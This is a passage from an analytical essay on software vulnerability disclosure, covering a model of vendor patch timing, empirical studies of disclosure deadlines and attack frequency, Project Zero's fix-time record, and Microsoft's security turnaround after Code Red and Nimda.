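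A vendor's share of the loss, *λ*, is usually well below 1 because its licence limits what customers can claim. Its losses are mainly lost sales and a damaged reputation. When it delays a patch by another week, it keeps all the savings on engineering but bears only *λ* of the extra harm. Society as a whole gets the same savings but bears all the harm, so the vendor waits longer than is best for society.

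Take an invented product, with time in months and money in thousands of dollars. Let *C* = 90/*τ*, so a patch costs 90 if it has to be ready in one month and 30 if the vendor has three. Let *l*(*y*) = 10*y*², so a second month of exposure does more damage than the first. Suppose that attackers never find the flaw by themselves (*F* = 0) and that the coordinator publishes after three months. The vendor then minimises 90/*τ* + 10*λ*(*τ* − 3)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

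*τ*²(*τ* − 3) = 4.5/*λ*.

A vendor that bears a fifth of its customers' losses (*λ* = 0.2) patches at about 4.25 months, and one that bears four-fifths patches at 3.47 months. Someone who counted the whole loss would patch at 3.39 months, given that publication happens at three months anyway.

Without a deadline, the vendor in this example has no reason to patch, because nobody is attacking its customers and every month of delay makes the patch cheaper. Society has no reason to want a patch either. A flaw that nobody else will ever find does no harm while it stays secret, so the total cost is also lowest if the coordinator never publishes. The example therefore doesn't support full disclosure, since publication would create the danger that the patch removes.

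The case for a deadline in this model therefore depends on rediscovery. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that attackers already know about the flaw when the vendor hears of it, and that otherwise they never find it, so *F* = 0.1 throughout. The table compares deadlines for a vendor with *λ* = 0.2. The total cost is the cost of the patch plus customers' expected losses.

| Deadline | Patch arrives if *F* = 0 | Total cost | Patch arrives if *F* = 0.1 | Total cost |
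|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.20 months | 76 | 3.16 months | 80 |
| 3 months | 4.25 months | 37 | 4.06 months | 49 |
| 4 months | 4.93 months | 27 | 4.64 months | 45 |
| 6 months | 6.53 months | 17 | 6.02 months | 51 |
| None | Never | 0 | 6.08 months | 52 |

If others might rediscover the flaw, the vendor patches in about six months even without a deadline. A deadline of a little over four months gives the lowest total loss. A one-month deadline gets the patch out soonest but is by far the worst choice, because cutting the deadline from three months to one brings the patch forward by less than a month, and customers spend longer exposed to attackers who have read the published details.

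The numbers are arbitrary, but the example illustrates what would justify shorter deadlines. If the chance that attackers already have the flaw rises from one in ten to one in two, the best deadline falls from about 4.2 months to about 2.6. If the chance of rediscovery stayed at one in ten but AI tools cut the cost of every patch to a tenth, the best deadline would fall to two months. Silvanovich bases the move to 30 days mainly on rediscovery. The model supports that emphasis, though researchers' estimates of how often rediscovery happens vary widely. The model probably exaggerates the importance of rediscovery in one respect, because it treats a single attacker who finds the flaw in secret as no less harmful than publication to every attacker at once.

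Arora, Telang and Xu's model also lets the vendor choose the quality of its patch, which bears on the complaint that deadlines produce bad patches. They found that a longer protected period before publication doesn't always lead to a better patch. When some customers can use a workaround once they hear of the flaw, the best protected period is shorter. But publication can then leave customers who have no workaround worse off.

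### Patches before and after publication

The model predicts that a vendor will patch sooner if its customers are about to be exposed. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. The data covered 420 vulnerabilities, many of which affected several vendors' products, giving 1,429 vulnerability-vendor pairs.

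The study used a hazard model, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients survive. The hazard here is the chance that a vendor that has not yet patched a flaw will do so on a given day. The method can include vendors that had still not released a patch when the study ended, which a simple average would have to leave out. It can also compare the hazard for the same flaw before and after it becomes public.

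Once a flaw was public, a vendor was about two and a half times as likely as before to release a patch on any given day. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated that instant disclosure would bring patches forward by about 35 days. They also found that open-source vendors patched faster than others, and that vendors fixed severe flaws sooner.

This is the best direct evidence that publicity makes vendors patch sooner, and the effect is large. It doesn't show that instant disclosure made customers safer. If a vendor takes 45 days to patch a publicly disclosed flaw instead of the 80 it would have taken in secret, the patch arrives 35 days sooner, but customers spend those 45 days exposed to anyone who read the announcement.

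It is also hard to be sure publication caused the difference, because nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. Suppose Ines had waited until Larkmail's engineers told her the patch was nearly done, and had then published a few days early. The patch would have followed within the week, and her announcement would have looked effective. CERT/CC negotiated dates with vendors, so some publications in the records may have come when they did because a patch was close, which would exaggerate the effect of publication.

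Other choices by finders can make the effect of publication look smaller than it is. Finders often publish because a vendor has ignored them, and a vendor that ignores private reports may also be slow to patch after publication. A finder may also keep quiet about the most dangerous flaws, which the vendor would have hurried to fix without public pressure. A hazard model can adjust for a flaw's severity score or the vendor's size, but not for private exchanges, such as an email in which an engineer promised a patch by a certain date.

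The threat of publication could also have a larger effect than the study measured for publication itself. The study compares vendors before and after publication, but a threat affects them before it. If a vendor finishes a patch on day 40 because it expects publication on day 45, the study counts the flaw as patched while secret. Such cases make vendors look faster before publication and so shrink the measured effect.

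### A reanalysis with the sign reversed

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-examines data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora, Krishnan and colleagues had released. In a simple plot of how long flaws stayed unpatched, publicly disclosed flaws took longer to fix than those disclosed only to the vendor, the opposite of what advocates of disclosure would expect. The post suggests that finders tended to report the dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first.

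The post checks this with a hazard model that accounts for severity, year and type of vendor. It concludes that patches took about 35 per cent longer after private reports than after public ones, in line with the popular belief. The gap was about 90 per cent for minor flaws and 13 per cent for severe ones.

The post seems to have its result backwards. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means that patches arrive at a higher rate, so customers wait less. The averaged coefficient for private reports is about +0.3, which means a patching rate about 35 per cent higher. The rest of the output fits this reading. Severe flaws and open-source products also have positive coefficients, and Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that vendors fixed both sooner.

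The average also combines years with different results. For a flaw of typical severity, the coefficients imply that vendors patched privately reported flaws at about 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001 and 1.4 times in 2002. In 2003 the ratio was about 0.7, so public flaws were patched faster. It is hard to see why publicity would slow vendors down in 2001 and speed them up two years later. A change in which flaws people chose to publish seems a more likely explanation.

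Shape of Code acknowledges that the model fits the data poorly and that its averaging involved "hand waving", so the analysis is too rough to overturn the 2010 study. But it shows that the estimated effect can change sign depending on how an analyst accounts for the choice to publish, which is a reason not to rely much on the exact figure of two and a half.

### Vendors that a deadline does not move

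In *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge*, Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2007) also modelled the vendor's decision and found that a time limit does not ensure that the vendor releases a patch.

That can happen when customers' losses are limited. In the invented example they grew without limit, so any vendor would eventually patch once the flaw was public. Suppose instead that losses stop at $50,000, perhaps because customers abandon the product, and that a patch costs $15,000 whenever the vendor makes it. A vendor that bears a fifth of the losses would lose at most $10,000, so it won't patch under a 30-day or a 90-day deadline, and publication only adds to the harm. If it bore half the losses, it could lose $25,000 and would rather pay for the patch.

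A deadline can make a vendor release a patch sooner, or release one it would otherwise have put off indefinitely, but only if exposure would hurt the vendor enough. Where it wouldn't, a customer who threatens to leave or a court that awards damages may be more effective than a shorter deadline. A deadline can also make a patch so expensive that the vendor gives up, which is the problem firms described when they told Project Zero that some vendors might stop trying to meet a 30-day deadline.

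### What publication costs the vendor

How much publication hurts a vendor therefore matters, and one way to measure this is by the vendor's share price. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, collected 146 announcements of flaws in the products of 18 listed companies over about five years. They used an event study, which compares a company's share price on the day of some news with the price expected without it.

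On average, a vendor lost about 0.6 per cent of its market value on the day a flaw in its software was announced. If no patch was available, it lost about 0.8 percentage points more. Losses were also larger for severe flaws and for flaws that could expose confidential information. It made no clear difference whether the vendor or an outsider had found the flaw.

The argument for deadlines depends on vendors losing more when a flaw is published before a patch is ready. A vendor that knows the publication date can avoid this extra loss by finishing the patch in time, but it could also do so by persuading finders to say nothing. Telang and Wattal think their result helps explain why vendors were lobbying for limits on disclosure. Competitors had also noticed that disclosure could hurt a vendor. One security company published a flaw in a rival's firewall on the day the rival usually held its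 annual meeting for US investors.

The average loss in market value was $860 million per announcement, which is hard to accept as a direct measure of *λ*. Telang and Wattal cite an estimate that a security fix costs $2,000 to $9,000 during testing and more than four to eight times as much after release. Even if an urgent patch cost a hundred times more than that, no vendor that cared about losing $860 million would let a deadline pass. Managers may dismiss a half-per-cent fall in the share price as noise, or expect the price to recover.

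The sample also came from newspapers and sources such as CERT, so it leaves out the many flaws that investors never heard of, for which the loss was presumably close to zero. Flaws without a patch may also have been worse in ways that the severity rating missed. The study is good evidence that publicity could hurt large vendors in the early 2000s, and perhaps give them a reason to write safer software, as some people believe happened at Microsoft. It did not measure whether the companies that lost most then patched faster.

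### Project Zero's record

Project Zero has the longest public record of a fixed deadline. Schoen (2022), a team member, wrote that vendors took an average of 67 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported in 2019, 54 days in 2020 and 52 in 2021. In 2021 only one fix missed both the deadline and the grace period. Vendor averages over the three years ranged from 25 days for Linux to 109 for Oracle, with Microsoft at 83, though Oracle's average covers only seven flaws.

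Schoen warned that the samples were small and that the researchers' choice of targets could affect the averages as much as vendors' behaviour did. The warning was justified, because much of the improvement came from a mixed group that did not contain the same products each year. This group, whose average fell from 63 days to 29, ranged from Adobe and Samsung to open-source projects, each of which received fewer reports. If Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux had kept their 2019 shares of the reports, their combined average would have fallen only from about 68 days to 62.

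The average fix time later rose by about a month, reversing the trend. Project Zero lists fix times for 37 flaws reported between June and December 2025. They took 81 days to fix on average, and 13 took more than 90. The deadline had stayed at 90 days, so something else caused the increase, perhaps partly the team's move towards chips and drivers.

Project Zero's list for 2026 favours quick fixes, as any list of recent reports does, because the slow ones haven't happened yet. The 57 flaws fixed by the list's last update, on 3 November, took an average of 48 days, with a median of 42, which looks much faster than in earlier years. But another 44 reports were still open within their deadlines, and six more were overdue.

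A fairer count includes only the 46 reports that were at least 90 days old by 3 November. Vendors had fixed 37 of them within 90 days and three slightly later, and had not fixed the other six. Five of those six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. If the unfixed flaws count as slow, the median rises to about 70 days. Vendors fixed only 21 of the 46 flaws within 60 days, and 15 within 30. Vendors working to a 90-day limit had no need to be quicker, so they might miss the new deadlines less often than these figures suggest, but most would have to patch faster to meet them.

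The high rate of fixes just after the 90-day deadline is the clearest sign that vendors pay attention to it. Project Zero (2019) counts 1,927 reports made between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of these flaws within 90 days, and 238 (80 per cent) of the remaining 298 during the 14-day grace period. At the average rate of the first 90 days, they would have fixed only about a quarter of the remainder in those 14 days. Project Zero offered grace only to vendors that promised a patch within that period, and those vendors evidently timed their releases to meet the extended deadline.

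The cluster of fixes around the deadline shows that vendors plan for it, but doesn't by itself show that the deadline made them faster. People often let work expand to fill the time available, so a deadline can slow down a vendor that would otherwise have been quick. A vendor that finishes on day 100 because the rules allow it might have finished on day 70 under a stricter rule, or on day 80 with no rule at all.

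Project Zero has two better examples. Over seven years, one vendor became 40 per cent faster at responding to reports about the same product, and another doubled how often it released security updates. Both avoid the problem of changing targets, but they don't rule out other causes, since large software companies were spending more on security over the same period and had other reasons to release updates more often.

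Deadlines may affect how soon vendors release patches more than how soon they write them. Schoen could measure the two stages separately for open-source browsers. Chrome's developers took about five days to make a patch public and another 25 to release it. For WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, the figures were about 12 days and 61. Writing WebKit patches faster would hardly have changed the total, but more frequent releases could have cut it by weeks. They would also have shortened the time attackers had to read a public patch before users could install it.

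Schoen added that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports better than other people's because they expect publication and trust the team's work. If other reports wait longer as a result, counting only the flaws Project Zero reported will overstate how much the deadline has helped users.

### A better test

Project Zero will cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 60 on 2 February 2027, which will provide something close to an experiment. Flaws reported in the weeks just before and just after that date should be similar, because the same researchers will be examining similar products from the same vendors. If deadlines make vendors patch sooner, the time to fix should drop sharply for the later reports. If vendors are getting faster for other reasons, such as AI tools that write patches, it should fall gradually on both sides of the date.

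The comparison will be hard to interpret. Vendors have known about the change since November 2026 and may speed up before it arrives. Anthropic also shortens its own deadlines on 1 January, so some vendors will be adjusting to two changes at once. Reports from finders who keep a 90-day deadline would help separate the causes. If vendors start taking longer to fix the flaws in those reports just as they get faster at fixing Project Zero's, they are probably only moving engineers from one group of flaws to the other.

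A coordinator could test this better by assigning deadlines at random. CERT/CC, for example, handles enough reports to give some vendors 45 days and others 90, both within the range it already considers normal. Each vendor would need the same deadline for all its flaws. Otherwise, it could fix the 45-day flaws first, and the shorter deadline would appear to work even if the vendor fixed no more flaws in total. The coordinator would also need to record which patches failed and which flaws attackers used before and after publication, because the model's one-month deadline produced the fastest patch but also the highest cost.

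Comparing one deadline with another would not show how much the threat of publication itself speeds up patching. A study would also need some vendors to receive reports with no deadline and believe that nobody would ever publish them. Such vendors may be hard to find after three decades of Bugtraq, CERT/CC's 45-day deadline and Project Zero.

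## Did public exploits cause Microsoft's security turnaround?

In the mid-1990s, the people who published security flaws worked mostly on Unix, so Microsoft had little reason to expect them to publish flaws in its software. They turned to Windows NT, Microsoft's system for business networks, in 1997. In 2002, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, wrote to employees that security was now their highest priority. Goerzen and Coleman argue that the hackers' campaigns, which damaged Microsoft's reputation, eventually coaxed it into changing. But two damaging worms, Code Red and Nimda, had also struck Microsoft's software a few months before Gates wrote.

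### Hackers against Windows

Jeremy Allison's tool, released in March 1997, extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT but did not unscramble them. On 11 April L0pht released L0phtCrack, which tried words from a dictionary and could then try every possible password of up to 14 characters. Mudge, who co-wrote it, told Lange that this took three days on an ordinary PC (*Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security*, 1997). Mike Nash, a marketing director at Microsoft, replied that an attacker would first need the administrator's password, and that 100,000 people had tested NT before its release. In July L0pht released a version that worked on logins captured from the network, so an attacker no longer needed the administrator's password. L0pht said it did this because Microsoft's fix had missed the actual problem.

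By then NT's flaws took up so much of Bugtraq that Russ Cooper, a security consultant, had started a separate list for them, NTBugtraq. That summer, Microsoft staff had dinner with several of their critics in Las Vegas, and the company's marketing director for NT told a reporter that hackers "do a service". Mudge thought someone had forced the Microsoft people to come.

On 3 August 1998 another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released Back Orifice, a program for controlling a Windows 95 or 98 computer remotely. Anyone who got it onto a machine could watch the screen, record keystrokes and read stored passwords. Cult of the Dead Cow (1998) counted at least 35,000 downloads by the end of that week. Microsoft (1998) replied in a bulletin that the program exposed no flaw in Windows, since users had to install it themselves or be tricked into doing so. The group agreed that Back Orifice used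 no bugs, but objected that Windows made all these functions available to any program.

Back Orifice is therefore an odd example of full disclosure, because Microsoft had no single flaw to patch. It still got the company's attention. Microsoft's Scott Culp emailed the group the next day to ask what vulnerabilities it had in mind, although the group said Microsoft had shown little interest in earlier reports. Microsoft (1999) also briefed customers two days before a version for Windows NT came out in July 1999. But the publicity also reached people with no interest in improving software. In Enterprise Systems Journal's *Remote Administrative Command GUI Wreaks Havoc on Windows* (1998), one administrator said that anyone who had heard of the program could now "test" it on an employer's network.

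Former L0pht members remember a more useful change from the same period. According to Wysopal (2024), in *BlueHat 2024 Day 1 Keynote*, Culp proposed in 1998 that L0pht send its findings to Microsoft first and publish them, with exploits, once there was a fix. That September Microsoft also began thanking finders by name in its bulletins, which helped consultants persuade their employers to let them report flaws. These memories are decades old, and L0pht's members disagree about what the group itself did. Wysopal says that until 2000 vendors learned of L0pht's findings from Bugtraq like everyone else, but another member told Fisher (2018), in *'Microsoft Was Freaking Out'*, that the group always made sure the vendor had a patch.

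Better evidence comes from *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*, an article Wysopal wrote in the summer of 2000 under his hacker name, Weld Pond. He reported that Microsoft and Lotus had lately been fixing flaws within two weeks of hearing about them from him, while researchers who had no intention of publishing told him that vendors treated them very differently. Wysopal was defending his own methods, and L0pht's fame may have earned it better service, but his account is close to the comparison that the statistical studies lacked, between researchers who would publish and those who would not. He also wrote that publication could hurry a patch but could not make a vendor test its products better before selling them, and that the same kinds of mistake kept coming back.

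### Code Red and Nimda

In May 2001 the security firm eEye told Microsoft about a flaw in IIS, its web server. A component included in every standard installation copied part of a web request into memory without checking its length. On 18 June Microsoft released a patch and eEye published an advisory. By the standards of the time, eEye had treated Microsoft well, but there was disagreement over how much it then disclosed to the public.

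IIS expanded each character of the request from one byte to two, which garbled an attacker's instructions and made the flaw harder to exploit. *All versions of Microsoft Internet Information Services, Remote buffer overflow* (Maiffret, 2001) explained how eEye got around this by flooding the server's memory with data until its own instructions lay where the garbled address pointed. eEye promised a demonstration that would only write a file, and withheld a more powerful one that it had given to Microsoft. It told administrators they could remove the component if they didn't need it, and advertised its own product, SecureIIS, which blocked the attack.

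On 13 July two administrators sent eEye records of a worm exploiting the flaw. This was Code Red, whose first two versions may have affected more than 250,000 machines (CERT/CC, 2001). Richard Smith of the Privacy Foundation said in PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned* (2001) that eEye's details might have helped the worm's author, and that the firm stood to sell more copies of SecureIIS if IIS was in trouble. Marc Maiffret of eEye answered that customers needed the details to check Microsoft's patch and update their intrusion detection systems. He added that an almost identical worm had appeared in February at Sandia National Laboratories, using an IIS flaw that Microsoft had patched in 1999.

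The Sandia worm shows that the author could write a worm without eEye's help. But Tim Toole, one of the two administrators who had found it, thought that the author had waited for someone to announce a newer hole and then adapted the worm to it. Code Red did not use eEye's trick for getting round the obstacle. Its requests, which administrators found in their logs, used a notation that let the author set both bytes of each character, so the author had either worked out another method or got one from somebody else. On this evidence, the announcement of the flaw mattered more than eEye's explanation of how to exploit it, and Microsoft's own bulletin would have announced the flaw anyway.

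Smith's other complaint was stronger. After Code Red appeared, eEye Digital Security (2001) published an annotated translation of the worm's code and a copy of the worm. Smith believed this had let someone produce the second version, which infected more machines than the first. Anyone whose server the worm had attacked could have obtained a copy, but the annotations saved work.

Nimda followed on 18 September. *Nimda Worm* (Ahmad, 2001), posted to Bugtraq that day, describes its spread through email attachments, infected web pages and known flaws in IIS. CERT/CC pointed out that a single Microsoft patch covered all the IIS flaws the worm used.

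As Culp complained that October, few customers had installed the available patches, so the quick fixes that publicity had prompted did not protect most of them. Those customers would have been safer with fewer flaws to begin with, unneeded features switched off and patches that were easier to install.

### The Gates memo and what followed

Steve Lipner, who was responsible for security response at Microsoft, recalls in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that the handling of the worms was "pretty awful and chaotic". Later in 2001, the team building the .NET framework for web services stopped all other work to review its code, and Lipner and his colleagues decided to try the same with Windows. In December, Michael Howard, co-author of a new book on writing secure code, spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Gates, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy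 Computing* (2022).

Gates sent his memo, "Trustworthy computing", on 15 January 2002. He told employees to fix security problems when they had to choose between that and adding features. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the memo as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top.

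Microsoft then halted work on Windows while more than 8,500 engineers took training and reviewed code. Gates told customers in an email that this took nearly twice the 30 days he had expected and cost over $100 million (quoted in Abreu, 2002, *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln*).

The company turned the exercise into a permanent routine, the Security Development Lifecycle. Lipner and Howard describe its stages in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005). Designers first list what an attacker might want from the product and how they could reach it (threat modelling). Programmers scan their code with tools that recognise common mistakes, and feed the program malformed data to see whether it fails (fuzzing). Before release, a separate security team reviews the product and can send it back to an earlier stage. By 2005 Microsoft was making the process compulsory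 for any product that businesses used or that connected to the internet.

In October 2003 Microsoft also began releasing most patches on the second Tuesday of each month, which administrators called Patch Tuesday. Until then it had released them at irregular intervals, sometimes several in a week. Administrators could now plan for patches, but a finished patch might wait weeks for its release date.

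Microsoft gave some of the work to its old critics. Wysopal recalls that the company hired @stake to examine the next version of its web server, IIS 6. The @stake team included Christien Rioux, who had written an exploit for Internet Explorer and the second version of Back Orifice. The team taught Microsoft's designers threat modelling and found bugs in IIS 6 by fuzzing. Another member, Window Snyder, later joined Microsoft and hosted BlueHat, a conference that brought hackers to talk to the company's engineers. The hackers' skills therefore contributed to the turnaround, whether or not the publicity they generated had started it.

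### Fewer bulletins

In 2004 Microsoft compared the number of security bulletins it issued for three products before and after it adopted the new methods. The Windows figures include only bulletins rated critical or important.

| Comparison | Length of each period | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003, from release | 320 days | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after its third service pack | 15 months | 13 | 3 |
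| Exchange 2000, before and after its third service pack | 21 months | 7 | 1 |

Microsoft counted the bulletins itself, and one bulletin can cover several flaws. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) explains that the company had to rate the Windows 2000 bulletins retroactively because its rating scale had changed. SQL Server and Exchange might have improved anyway, since finders had already had a couple of years to find the obvious flaws. The Windows comparison is fairer because it covers the same period in each product's life. In *Security a work in progress for Microsoft*, Lemos (2004) gives figures for the first six months that point the same way, with 21 critical flaws in Windows 2000 and 6 in its successor.

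IIS 6 had the most striking record, with one bulletin in its first two years, for a component that was off by default. But the Blaster worm of August 2003 used a flaw that Microsoft's code review had missed. Lipner and Howard thought it was too early for conclusive claims, and the older products that most customers still ran had changed much less.

### Who persuaded Microsoft

Gates gave his reasons in the memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. He cited the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and a number of "highly publicized computer viruses", and he feared that businesses would not adopt .NET, on which he had staked the company's future, unless they trusted it. He did not mention hackers or disclosure, though he noted that new flaws came to light every week in all kinds of software. Many of those flaws came from people who published what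 they found. Like Wysopal in 2000, he thought Microsoft already fixed flaws quickly and needed to ship fewer of them.

His chief technology officer, Craig Mundie, openly opposed publicizing flaws. In eWeek's *Trusting in Microsoft* (2002), he said that people would not buy from a company they didn't trust, but also that describing a flaw drew attackers to it and hurt more people than it helped. Executives had a reason not to credit hackers, so their failure to do so is weak evidence that hackers had no influence.

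Microsoft found its customers harder to ignore. After Nimda, the consultancy Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to "immediately investigate alternatives" to IIS and named two competing web servers, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001). At least one insurer was already charging IIS users up to 15 per cent more, although eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS* found no others planning to follow. Lemos reports that Microsoft's executives admitted that attacks had led businesses to delay buying new products, and that early signs of this had prompted Gates to act.

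The government's part is harder to date. Route Fifty's *Gilligan urges agencies to push for safer software* (2001) reports that John Gilligan, an Air Force technology official, urged federal agencies in October 2001 to demand safer software. In March 2002 he told USA Today that he had met senior Microsoft executives and that the company could lose the Air Force's business. If those meetings came after the memo, they can't have caused it, though they may have helped keep Microsoft to its promise.

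Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) attributed the memo to Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You", an email worm from 2000. Wysopal, who has an incentive to credit L0pht, also puts the worms first in explaining the memo, along with flaws that arrived faster than Microsoft could fix them.

A defender of full disclosure could reply that Code Red used a published flaw, so publication caused the turnaround after all. That may be true, but the turnaround would then have depended on a damaging attack, whereas people on Bugtraq in 1994 argued that embarrassment would move vendors before anyone got hurt. The reply would also give the worm's author as much credit as eEye, which published the flaw. And it doesn't account for "I Love You", which spread when people opened an attachment and needed no published flaw.

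Publication may also have influenced Microsoft by raising the cost of its flaws. *What security push?*, a post from CERIAS, Purdue's security centre, cites a Microsoft employee who said that responding to a major flaw often cost the company close to $1 million. At that rate, the 40 serious bulletins of Windows 2000's first 320 days cost about $40 million, and a $100 million effort to prevent flaws could have saved money. The figure is hearsay, but a vendor that can't ignore reports of flaws has a reason to ship fewer of them, and by 2000 publicity had made such reports hard for Microsoft to ignore.

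### Oracle as a comparison

These pressures reached Microsoft within a few months of one another, so their effects can't be separated using Microsoft's history alone. A useful comparison would be a vendor that faced public exploits but no major worm, and the database maker Oracle nearly fits. In late 2001 it began advertising its software as "unbreakable", and within months researchers had published ways to break it. Yet Oracle had no regular patch schedule until January 2005, when it began issuing patches every quarter. That July the researcher Alexander Kornbrust published six flaws that Oracle still had not fixed about two years after he reported them.

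This suggests that embarrassment alone was not enough, and that Microsoft would have moved more slowly without the worms. But the companies differed in other ways. Databases usually sit behind a company's outer defences, and their owners dislike interrupting them for patches, so Oracle's customers may have pressed it less. Some did press it, including the US Energy Department, whose September 2003 contract required Oracle to deliver its database with secure settings, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, Dell Snag Air Force Deal*. Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, told Lemos a few months later that Microsoft's new focus on security, and its admission that it had lost sales over the issue, proved that customers could demand better products.

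## Does publication arm attackers, or do they already know?

Code Red raised the question of whether its author needed eEye's advisory, and the same question comes up with every published flaw. The harm from publishing depends partly on how much attacks increase afterwards. It also depends on how long the flaw would otherwise have stayed secret, because publication doesn't help an attacker who already knows about it.

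### SQL Slammer

On 25 January 2003 a worm called SQL Slammer spread through Microsoft's database program, SQL Server. It infected at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. The worm was 376 bytes long and only sent copies of itself to random addresses, but the traffic put cash machines out of service.

The worm exploited another unchecked copy into memory. David Litchfield, a British researcher, had reported the flaw to Microsoft, which released a patch in July 2002. Soon afterwards he demonstrated the flaw at the Black Hat conference and published sample code, which the worm's author used as a template. Litchfield recognised his own work in the worm. He thought the author could have written the worm without his code, but that it had probably saved some time.

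Litchfield had waited for the patch, as Microsoft wanted, and customers then had six months to install it. Many didn't know they needed to, because other companies' products included a small edition of SQL Server. So many machines were still unpatched in January 2003 that a worm author who took slightly longer, without the sample code, would have found nearly as many victims. But this can't be tested, and one worm is little evidence of what publication usually does.

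### Counting attacks before and after

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied traffic recorded by 14 honeypots, which are computers that exist only to attract attacks. The recordings covered nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from a public catalogue and searched the recordings for traffic typical of an attack on each one. Because they searched afterwards, they could also count attacks made while a flaw was still secret.

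On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch and 16 days after a flaw was announced with one. This suggests that attackers were learning from patches long before AI could read them.

The study is less reliable on how much attacks increased. Arora and colleagues compared public flaws with those that were still secret, and estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per machine per day and that a later patch removed 0.48. But they seem to have made a sign error. Attacks on public, unpatched flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between two of the periods in January 2003, and the calculation counts this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, publication adds only about 0.25 attacks a day, and a later patch makes almost no difference. In a separate regression that follows each flaw over time, attacks rose by 0.11 a day after publication and by another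 0.17 after a patch. Both methods suggest that publication attracts attackers, but only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks, which is too few to show how large the effect is.

Some attackers apparently didn't wait for publication. With each flaw counted once per period, the honeypots recorded attacks on secret flaws in 37 of 214 cases, or 17 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for patched flaws. Some of the early traffic may have been aimed at older flaws that looked similar. Honeypots contain nothing worth stealing, so they also miss attackers who choose their victims.

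Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, found that some attackers had exploited flaws before they were disclosed. They worked at the security firm Symantec, which had records of the programs downloaded on 11 million customers' computers since 2008. They listed the malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws and checked whether any had appeared in those records before the flaw was disclosed. They found 18 flaws that had been exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously identified as zero-days. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before disclosure.

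For 15 of the 18 flaws, attacks before disclosure reached no more than about a hundred of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

The larger multiples sound more alarming than they should, because some start from an attack on one or two machines. Bilge and Dumitras also counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it, which aren't quite the same thing. Their method missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had found by other means, often because the attackers kept altering their files or hid the exploit in a document. Early attacks were therefore probably more common than the study shows. Even so, the change in counting can't easily explain a thousandfold increase.

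Some of the increase may come from attackers who already knew about the flaw and expected it to stop being useful soon. In 2011 the attackers who broke into the security company RSA sent their exploit to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public. In 2004 the Witty worm appeared less than 48 hours after the flaw it used was disclosed, and some people suspected that its author had held it back until a patch was close.

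*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way, which neither of the other studies does. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. According to a Temple University summary of the research, the total number of attacks did not change, but they came earlier and stopped sooner. Earlier attacks are still bad for users, because fewer of them have installed the patch in the early weeks.

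### How long a secret lasts

These increases matter less if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often that happens.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied the records of a private group that developed exploits and kept them secret. The records covered more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Other people found and made public about 5.7 per cent of the flaws underlying the stockpile in a typical year, and 40 per cent over the full 14 years.

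The better-known yearly figure is a median, so it takes little account of years in which many of the secrets came out together. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, assuming a constant risk of discovery. That implies that about 13.5 per cent of secret flaws become known each year, more than twice the median. Their 90-day median, 0.87 per cent, has the same weakness. A 30-day embargo still carries some risk, even though the median for 30-day periods was zero because in most months nobody published any of the group's flaws.

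Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked instead at flaws reported to the makers of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. A second party independently reported 12.7 per cent of the more than 2,600 flaws, including 10.8 per cent of those in Chrome and 21.9 per cent of those in Android. An earlier version of the paper put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The revised version removed duplicates that came from the same person or from Google's own automated testing.

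The samples differ in ways that would produce different rates. Many people hunt for flaws in browsers and phones, often with the same automated tools, and they tend to find the same ones. Exploit developers may search by hand in less obvious places. The two studies also count different events. The RAND study counts a rediscovery only when somebody makes it public, so it would miss a foreign intelligence agency that found the flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues also count private reports, but almost nobody reports a flaw after the patch is out, so their count stops there. Their 12.7 per cent is therefore closer to the share of embargoes in which a second finder turned up than to a yearly rate. That makes it more useful to someone like Ines, who has reported a flaw and is waiting for a patch.

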